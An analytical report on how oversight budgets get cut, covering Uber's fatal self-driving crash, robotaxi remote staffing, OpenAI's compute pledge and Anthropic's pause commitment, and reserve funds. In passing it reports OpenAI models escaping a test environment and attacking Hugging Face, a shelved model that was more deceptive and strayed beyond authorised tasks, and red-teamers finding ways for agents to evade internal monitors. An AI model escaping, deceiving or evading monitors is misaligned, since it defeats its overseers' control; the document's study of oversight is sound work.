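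In September and October 2017, Uber gave both operators' jobs to the person in the driver's seat. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that let an operator log an event with one or two touches. Uber told investigators that the tablet made logging simple enough for one person to do both jobs, and that having one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars.

The tablet improved only the tagging. The second operator, who had done the tagging, could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety and given the remaining operator more to do, including using the tablet, which required looking away from the road.

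### The last safeguard

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

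The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if doing so could soften a crash but not prevent it. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

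The operator was the remaining safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The operator had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes, so the extra work did not distract her at the time of the crash. The absence of a second operator probably mattered more, since a colleague would have had a good chance of noticing a television show. But taggers spent part of their time looking at a laptop, so a second operator might not have prevented the crash.

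### Automation complacency

People tend to stop watching a system that seldom fails. Researchers call this automation complacency and have found it in air traffic control, aviation crashes and simulated industrial plants. The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

An operator's complacency can cancel out improvements in the car. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its operator misses one in 100 of them, so one mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the car's mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the operator gets bored and misses one in five. Now a mistake gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

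Uber's system was not especially reliable. According to Fortune (2018), internal documents from March 2017 showed that Uber's drivers had to take over much more often than drivers at other companies. The software may have improved by the autumn. But a system that fails often enough to be unsafe can still run long enough between failures for its operator to stop paying attention.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips, so the Board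 should not have put the operator first. She still chose to stream a show, and the Board treated that as deliberate. But Green's point is more useful for staffing decisions, because a company that relies on a lone operator to watch each mostly reliable system should expect some operators to look away.

### Who watched the operators

Each car had a camera facing the driver's seat, so Uber could have known that some operators were looking away. But managers rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine.

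Uber encouraged operators to report each other, which was easier when they worked in pairs. Removing the second operator probably also weakened the video checks, because fewer colleagues were present to report behavior that would prompt a review. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the Tempe operator before the crash. If her earlier trips were like the last one, a few minutes of video would have been enough to reveal a problem. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

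The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan, no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also responsible for safety. A proposal to remove one of the two operators from each car therefore did not need approval from anyone independent of the people running the road tests.

### Cost, mileage and deadlines

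Uber told investigators that it moved from two operators to one because tagging had become simpler and the fleet was larger. The evidence that cost was a reason is weaker. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Quartz that Uber had presented the change as a step toward having no operators, but had also admitted that it was meant to cut costs. Route Fifty's *Uber Has Terminated Its Self-driving Car Operators In Pittsburgh* (2018), which reprints the Quartz article, gives operators' pay in Pittsburgh as $24 an hour plus benefits.

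None of these reasons involves a mileage goal or a deadline. It is reasonable to infer that Uber wanted more test miles, since more cars would produce them, and that it was in a hurry to reach driverless operation, but neither inference shows that a particular target led Uber to remove the second operator.

With one operator per car, Uber could run up to twice as many cars for the same wage bill. This is the dilution described earlier, except that here managers did it deliberately.

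### What Uber restored

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

| | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Job of the person in the driver's seat | Watching the road and tagging events | Watching the road |
| Check on attention | Rare reviews of video | A camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor after several seconds of looking away |
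| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate safety department |

The braking systems turned out to be compatible once Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on which system should take priority.

Uber funded closer oversight of each car partly by testing much less. It laid off about 100 operators in Pittsburgh in July 2018 and planned to hire about 55 "mission specialists" with broader training, Route Fifty reported. The NTSB said the second operator and the new camera only began to address the problems it had found.

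### Remote staff in 2026

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, runs its cars without an operator on board. Remote assistants respond when a car asks for help, for instance by suggesting a path around an obstacle. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). Some of those cars would have been parked or charging, so each assistant probably covered fewer than 43 cars on the road. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty.

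These figures are not comparable with Uber's one operator per car, because Uber's operator was supposed to watch the whole trip, while nobody at Waymo watches a car continuously. One Waymo assistant can serve many cars because each request takes only seconds.

That month, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven refused to say how often those staff step in, and that no federal standards cover the work. Markey then asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had urged NHTSA to make developers submit safety assessments, including how they would keep operators attentive. At the time, 16 developers had submitted assessments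 voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

The companies' replies to Markey differ in how much they disclose about staffing. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, said a truck should pull over safely if no remote assistant answers, but gave no staffing figures. Waymo gave its number of assistants but withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. Tesla gave no headcount, though its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

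Zoox, another robotaxi company, described the most useful safeguard. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. A company that limits its fleet this way cannot reduce oversight per car just by growing, unless it also lowers its estimate of how much help each car needs.

### The evidence for removing people

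Waymo's reply also gives the strongest evidence that a car can drive safely without an operator on board. Over its first 127 million fully autonomous miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. This record is a good reason to keep operators out of the cars, but it cannot have been the reason for removing the first operators, because the cars had not yet driven those miles.

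Waymo does not seem to assume that its American results will hold everywhere. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Have 16 Times Fewer Serious Crashes Than You* (2026), by August 2026 the company was claiming that its cars had 16 times fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its first robotaxis in Munich would not drive themselves.

Tesla's case is harder to judge, partly because it is unclear when the safety monitors left the cars. Tesla told Markey in March 2026 that it had run a "fully autonomous" service in Austin since June 2025, but Elon Musk, its chief executive, had announced the removal of the onboard monitors only in January 2026. IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026) reports that signs of the whole Austin fleet running without monitors first appeared in August and came from the creator of a website that tracks the cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally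 be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also describes this only as a possibility.

*Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and over a million by 3 September. A million miles is less than 1% of Waymo's total and too few to show much about rare, serious crashes. Tesla may have based its decision to remove monitors on earlier miles driven with them on board. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by a commentator critical of the company, argues from federal crash reports that robotaxi crashes have since risen faster than mileage. In such a small fleet, a few crashes could produce that result, and so could a move to busier streets.

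### Evidence first, or the cut first

When Uber went from two safety operators per car to one, it had reason to think one person could handle the tagging, but it had not shown that one person would watch the road as well as two.

Uber's good crash record was also weak evidence that one operator would be enough, because the cars had two on board for most of the time it covers. From September 2016 until the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with cars driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two.

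Uber could have run a better test with the motorised dummies it already used on a closed course to train operators for pedestrians stepping into the road. It could have sent out a dummy after an hour of uneventful driving, sometimes with one operator in the car and sometimes with two. As with planted test cases, a few hundred trials would probably have been enough to reveal any sizeable difference between one operator and two. The cameras could also have shown how often operators looked away on public roads.

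The next cuts may be to remote staff. Waymo says its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves, and that staffing will change accordingly. But a car can send a request only when its software detects that it might need help. Uber's software did not detect the danger in Tempe until 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote assistant to help. The number of requests also would not show how often remote assistants give wrong answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

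An AI company faces a similar decision when its monitors send fewer cases to human reviewers. The AI system may be behaving better, or the monitors may be missing more problems. If reviewers find few problems in the cases they receive, they may have stopped looking carefully. Before cutting staff, the company could test both the monitors and the reviewers with planted cases, then repeat the test with the smaller team while the full one is still in place.

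## Voluntary promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can try to protect safety spending by publicly promising it before anyone proposes a cut. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems. Later that year, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI disbanded the main team behind its promise within a year, and Anthropic dropped its commitment in February 2026. Yet both companies have since delayed models for safety reasons.

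### How much OpenAI promised

OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. The announcement did not state how much compute OpenAI had secured or whether that included chips on order. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could count compute used elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

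The timing was just as unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. One said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year followed by a large final instalment. The article's headline also leaves out the words "secured to date", which makes it easy to misread the pledge as a share of whatever computing power OpenAI has at the time.

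Suppose OpenAI ran 100,000 chips in the year from July 2023, then doubled the number each year. Over four years it would use 1.5 million chip-years of computing, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in first year | Chips in fourth year | Chip-years over four years | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5.3% |
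| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 1% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the growing total | 20,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |

The largest total is 15 times the smallest. Even a constant 20,000 chips a year would fall from 20% of OpenAI's computing in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, the dilution described earlier.

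The pledge can be read in so many ways that outsiders can hardly show OpenAI broke it. Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. That would be a clear breach if the team was due 20% every year, but the team might have been on schedule if it was due 5% a year. OpenAI could also still deliver most of the total before the four years end in July 2027.

### Refused requests for chips

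OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter, so keeping a four-year promise depended on 16 rounds of budgeting. Between rounds, researchers could ask for extra capacity. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests, even though it was using far less than 20%. The sources also said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals and that other executives took part in the decisions.

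One source said the team had been short of chips from the start, and five said the shortage got worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips.

Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024. The company then disbanded their team of about 25 people and reassigned its members, less than 11 months into the four years. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time, according to Fortune (2024).

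Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike's public statement supports their account of a shortage, though it doesn't confirm the exact share. OpenAI may have had good reasons for some refusals. A team of 25 might not have made good use of a fifth of the company's chips, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said afterwards that they wanted to put more emphasis on testing models in development. Still, the team kept asking for chips it didn't get, so a lack of projects doesn't explain its low use.

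### What the pledge shows about oversight budgets

OpenAI promised the computing power for research and described it as an addition to its work on the safety of current models, so the refusals did not leave any ChatGPT traffic unchecked.

But oversight uses the same chips, and some oversight staff have to request them the same way. A safeguard classifier that runs on every exchange gets its computing power automatically unless someone switches it off. People who test the classifier, retrain it or investigate old incidents need a separate allocation, as the Superalignment team did. An AI company short of chips would therefore probably cut testing before live monitoring. Its monitors would keep running but slowly go out of date, and managers would have the grace period that Repenning and Sterman describe.

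The case also shows that a public promise helps little if the people who allocate chips every quarter can ignore it. The team relied on Sutskever's standing in the company and had nothing to replace it when he left.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly since then. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, apparently the successor to Superalignment, according to Gizmodo. In July the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as OpenAI merged safety and research under one leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety.

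Uber's head of operations had likewise been responsible for safety, but Glaese also leads OpenAI's work on alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which differ less than the denial suggests. In both, senior staff take charge of separate risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and OpenAI added that the senior staff all report to Saachi Jain,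 its head of safety.

None of this shows that OpenAI is spending less on safety. Specialists who work alongside researchers may find problems sooner than a separate team would. But a company that spreads oversight across several teams may no longer track its total oversight spending, and a cut in one team could go unnoticed.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned that autumn. Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026) reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, he had left the week before his resignation became public on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that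 learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing in scale as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

Robinson objected more to haste and culture than to money. If he is right, a protected budget would not be enough, because safety staff would also need time to use it before the next launch.

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), while the researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Whoever is right, staff's willingness to raise concerns matters for any promise a company makes without publishing figures. Outsiders learned of the chip shortage in 2024 only because people who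 knew the team's work talked about it.

### A shelved model and wider monitoring

OpenAI's reorganised safety staff still had influence in September, when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Twin Cities News Talk's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) mentions the delay and Robinson's call for safety standards like those of the nuclear industry.

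Holding back a trained model is expensive because the company has already paid for the training and has to wait for the revenue. OpenAI's decision to do so is therefore better evidence of its priorities than any statement about them. But the wait was short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if a delay threatened its place in the market.

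In October, OpenAI also extended its monitoring after outsiders tested it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the test in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) states that the company now monitors every such run, and every evaluation, of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

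This statement concerns models in training and testing, not the ones customers use, but it is more useful than the 20% pledge because it describes oversight capacity. Someone with access to OpenAI's records could check whether it monitors every run, and the share of runs monitored does not shrink as the company trains more models. But OpenAI could keep its word with a cheap monitor that misses most problems, and outside testers could discover this only if the company gave them access again.

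### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards as the company's models become more capable. Under earlier versions, the company committed to pausing training if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The policy did not set a budget for safeguards, but it gave managers a reason to fund them, because neglecting them could delay the next model.

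Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026, when it published version 3.0. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks all leading developers should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also thought a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without government help.

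These reasons are strongest for a long pause, during which a company could lose its place among the leading developers. They are much weaker for everyday monitoring. Anthropic's own classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing cost of serving one large model, so a rival that went without them could hardly charge less. But removing the threat of a pause weakened one incentive to pay for safeguards of every kind.

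Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which outsiders can dispute. METR reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded that the company had understated how fast its AI progress was accelerating.

### A delay without an obligation

Nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, Anthropic chose to slow down alone. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model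 for capabilities research.

A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had interpreted the company's share prospectus to mean that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The six-week delay proved him wrong, but only slightly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is presumably shorter than the delay partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it.

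Like OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, this delay was a choice by the company's leaders that no published promise required. Leaders or their successors can therefore reverse such decisions.

### Who can change Anthropic's promises

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not require them to spend a set amount on oversight. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, so the victims of an AI-assisted crime could not.

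Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic says the trustees do not profit from its success. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five trustee seats were filled in October. The trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

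Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a single special share, so public shareholders can hold at most 49.9%, however many shares they buy. If most of the founders cannot agree, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share expires after 90 days in which fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

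The trust's own power is limited. Its outside lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of shareholders served as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. After reading the October prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

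None of these people has to approve an ordinary cut. Anthropic's managers could normally halve the number of reviewers without a shareholder vote. The trustees could replace directors who allowed it, and the new board could replace the chief executive, but the trustees would first have to find out about the cut. They might also consider replacing directors too drastic a response to a modest cut.

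Because of the founders' votes, outside investors who want higher profits cannot vote Anthropic's leaders out for spending too much on oversight. But the founders still have reason to care about the share price, since each owns about 240 million ordinary shares. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, but a founder who plans to sell shares and donate the money also benefits from a high sale price. In Stein's model, managers' temptation to inflate profit depends on how much stock they will soon sell, not on how many votes they have.

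OpenAI reached an agreement about its structure with state attorneys general in October 2025. Fortune quotes a commentator who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement, should the structure make it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. OpenAI would have to ask the attorneys general for that change, but it could refuse its researchers' requests for chips without telling anyone outside the company.

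### Missing terms

The promises and the delay differ in how precisely the companies defined them, but all lack a penalty.

| Promise | Defined quantity | Who controls it | Outside check | Announced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% pledge (2023) | A share of an unpublished total, with no yearly schedule | Executives, not the research team | None | None |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause (until 2026) | A condition for pausing, with no budget | Anthropic's leaders | Limited | None for dropping it |
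| OpenAI's monitoring of training runs (2026) | Every run of its strongest models | No named person | Three-week test of the earlier system | None |
| Anthropic's training delay (2026) | At least six weeks | Anthropic's leaders | None announced | None |

OpenAI could have supplied most of the missing terms in 2023. In the example with 100,000 chips, it could have promised 5,000 of them in every quarter, let the team's leaders assign them, and asked an auditor to check the usage records. The leaders would not have needed permission for each project, and the auditor could have reported a shortfall after three months.

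A penalty is harder to design because someone has to be entitled to collect it. Under a one-way balancing account, PG&E owes unspent inspection money to the customers who paid it. Nobody had paid OpenAI for Superalignment research, so it owed nobody anything when it refused to provide the chips. Selling shares changes this only slightly. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but a company that accurately warns them its plans may change can still cut its oversight budget.

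Setting assets aside would make a promise less dependent on next quarter's budget. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. A company could endow oversight this way, but a fund that held only the company's shares would lose value when the share price fell. That is probably when managers would most want to cut oversight spending.

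## Reserve funds for future repairs: Florida condominiums and nuclear plants

Condominium owners in Florida and the owners of American nuclear plants both set money aside for expensive work that may be decades away. For years, condominium owners could vote to skip the payments, while the owner of a nuclear plant usually has to build up a fund outside its managers' control. Both funds hold cash or investments, unlike a provision, which is only an entry in the accounts.

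### How condominium owners could vote to save nothing

In a condominium, each household owns its flat, and an association of all the owners maintains the shared parts, such as the roof and the garage. The association charges regular fees, part of which can go into a reserve for large repairs. Florida law required associations to budget for reserves but let the owners vote to pay less into them or nothing at all.

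Such a vote could be easy to win. Under the state's condominium statute, published by the Florida Senate, most decisions need only a majority of the votes represented at a meeting with a quorum. Owners can vote on reserves by proxy. Where the majority rule applied to reserves and half of all votes made a quorum, owners with just over a quarter of the votes could stop everyone's reserve payments.

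Suppose a building of 100 flats will need $6 million of concrete repairs in 30 years. Ignoring interest and inflation, each flat should pay in $2,000 a year. An owner who plans to sell in five years saves $10,000 by voting to waive the payments. If nobody ever pays in, each flat's owner in year 30 gets a bill for $60,000. Buyers would offer less for a flat in a building with no reserve, which would discourage waivers, but only if they knew what repairs were coming and what they would cost.

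The seller is in much the same position as a manager who cuts an oversight budget and changes jobs three years later. The other owners have more at stake because they still live in the building.

### The collapse at Surfside

Champlain Towers South, a 12-storey condominium with 136 flats in Surfside, near Miami, partly collapsed early on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal research agency, investigated for almost five years. In June 2026 it concluded that the failure had begun about three weeks before the collapse, at the connections between the pool deck and two columns in the garage below (NIST, 2026). Neighbouring connections took on the extra load until they failed too. When the deck broke away from the tower, it damaged two of the joints holding the tower up.

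NIST's *Video Transcript* (2026) describes visible warnings before the collapse. Three weeks before, a planter wall on the deck cracked and a nearby gate jammed. Two weeks later the gate jammed again, and water began running down one of the two columns. On the last day, a leak in the garage ceiling grew from a drip to a stream.

Most of the weakness dated from the building's construction in 1981. In some places the design gave the deck less than half the strength the building code required. The builders then set the upper steel bars too deep in the concrete and too far apart. Planters and paving added weight. NIST thinks that corrosion, made worse by ineffective waterproofing, most likely used up the remaining safety margin.

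Better upkeep might therefore have delayed the collapse, but the building's history also shows that repair money can go to the wrong job. About 15 years after construction, the deck was cracking and leaking, so the association paid for a major repair. Contractors laid a waterproof membrane, sand and new paving, which added weight to a slab that was already too weak.

NIST investigated the technical cause of the collapse, so its findings do not show whether the association had saved enough for repairs or whether a full reserve would have prevented the collapse. An engineer who checked only for wear could have missed the faults in the original design.

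A judge later approved a settlement of more than $1 billion for deaths and injuries, Newsday reported. That is over $7 million per flat, far more than most households could pay. So even owners who live with the danger would not bear the full cost of a disaster, which is another example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

### The 2022 law

The year after the collapse, Florida passed an act, reprinted in Florida Legislature's *New Condo Rules* (2022), that requires many associations to commission a structural integrity reserve study. The study estimates when the main parts of the building will need repair or replacement, and how much the association should save each year.

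The act also bars owners from waiving or reducing reserves for listed items, including the roof, the load-bearing structure and waterproofing, and restricts the use of those reserves for anything else. Associations must post their studies online. But the cash stays in the association's own accounts, under a board that the owners elect.

These rules were hardest on buildings that had saved least. Suppose the owners in the 100-flat example have paid nothing into the reserve for 20 years. They now have ten years to raise $6 million, so each owner must pay $6,000 a year instead of $2,000. Some owners will have bought recently and gained nothing from the earlier waivers, except perhaps a lower purchase price.

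### The relief of 2025

Florida loosened the rules in 2025 with a bill that the state House passed 112 to 0. The bill moved the deadline for the first studies from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025 and gave associations several ways to lower the payments.

One is borrowing. An association can now meet the requirement with a loan, a line of credit or a special assessment (a one-off charge to owners). A majority of all the votes in the association must approve this, not just a majority of those represented at a meeting, according to FAIA, which represents Florida's insurance agents. The loan or line of credit must also be large enough to cover reserves that owners skipped earlier, according to Elite Learning's *FL Community Association Manager Continuing Education*.

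Borrowing is better than a waiver because the repair can go ahead. But later owners still have to pay for it, much as they do after a waiver, and they also pay interest. A line of credit also depends on the lender still being willing to lend when the work falls due.

Associations can also pool their reserves for different repairs and use a "baseline" plan, which only has to keep the balance from falling below zero. Suppose a building needs a $2 million roof in five years and $2 million of waterproofing in 15. With separate accounts and equal yearly payments, the association must save $400,000 a year for the roof and $133,000 for the waterproofing, or $533,000 in all. With a pooled baseline plan, it can save $400,000 a year for five years, spend it all on the roof, and then save $200,000 a year for the waterproofing. Owners pay 25% less for the first five years, but if the roof costs more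 than expected, the pool has no other money to cover the difference.

Elite Learning notes that the law lets structural items share a reserve pool only with each other, so a board cannot use the roof money to repaint the lobby. A board can switch to pooling without asking the owners.

Pressure for more relief has continued. In November 2025 an owner asked a newspaper's legal columnist whether associations could still reduce their reserves, because paying in full would be an "unnecessary hardship" after all the work already done on the building. Adams (2025) replied in *New Reserve Laws Exempt Certain Buildings* that the answer depends on whether the study requirement covers the building. Under the 2026 statute, also on the Florida Senate's website, owners can still vote to waive or reduce reserves for items outside the structural list, such as resurfacing a car park. The deadline for the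 first studies passed less than a year ago, so it is too early to tell whether buildings are in better repair.

### A minimum that the regulator sets

After a nuclear plant closes, its owner must clean up the radioactivity until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can end the plant's licence. This cleanup, called decommissioning, costs hundreds of millions of dollars when the plant no longer earns anything. The NRC therefore requires owners to arrange the money while the plant is running, under section 50.75 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*.

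The rule sets a minimum for each reactor. For a pressurised water reactor, the more common of the two American types, the formula is

minimum = base × (0.65 L + 0.13 E + 0.22 B)

The base is $105 million, in January 1986 dollars, for a reactor that produces at least 3,400 megawatts of heat. For a smaller reactor it is $75 million plus $8,800 per megawatt, with any reactor below 1,200 megawatts counted as 1,200. L, E and B are the current costs of labour, energy and burying radioactive waste, each divided by its 1986 level. The weights are roughly each cost's share of the total in 1986.

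The owner has to update the figure every year. *Report on Waste Burial Charges* (Short and Toyooka, 2025) gives the burial factors for 2024. The table shows the calculation for a 3,400-megawatt reactor in Texas that buries all its waste in the state, using numbers from a draft of the same report.

| Cost | Weight | Multiple of 1986 cost | Weight × multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 0.65 | 3.20 | 2.080 |
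| Energy | 0.13 | 3.373 | 0.438 |
| Waste burial | 0.22 | 6.650 | 1.463 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 3.981 |

Multiplying $105 million by 3.981 gives a minimum of $418 million. Burial costs have risen so much faster than the other costs that they now make up 37% of the total.

The result depends heavily on where the waste goes. By the same formula, a reactor of this size in South Carolina would need about $1.17 billion if all its waste were buried at that state's own site. Short and Toyooka also give a factor for sending most of the waste to a cheaper site in Utah, which lowers the minimum to about $560 million, and they leave the choice to the owner. The two reactors at Catawba, in South Carolina, each have a minimum of $559 million, so their owner evidently assumed that most of the waste would go to Utah. That assumption is reasonable if the Utah site is still open and still cheap when the reactors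 close in about 2043.

### Money that managers cannot reach

An owner can set aside the whole amount at the start or build it up over the plant's life in what the NRC calls an external sinking fund. Either way, the money goes into a trust or similar account "outside the administrative control of the licensee". The owner can also use insurance, a surety bond or a guarantee from its parent company.

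A nuclear plant's owner can rely on gradual saving alone only if it can recover the full cost from customers, through regulated prices or a charge they cannot avoid. A company that sells power at market prices must also have a guarantee or something equivalent. An AI company would be in the same position, because its customers can leave.

NRC's *Decommissioning Trust Provisions* (2002) tightened the trust terms for plants without regulated prices. Their trusts generally may not buy securities of the plant's owner or of any other company that runs a power reactor, and the owner may not manage the investments. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would not meet the first restriction because it holds the company's own shares.

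Before decommissioning starts, the trustee can make few payments beyond the fund's running costs unless the NRC has had 30 working days' notice. If the NRC objects in writing, the trustee may not pay. The money can be spent only on decommissioning or moved into another approved form of assurance. Nuehring (2025) notes in *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment* that an owner may spend up to 3% of the fund early, and another 20% after sending the NRC a plan for the work.

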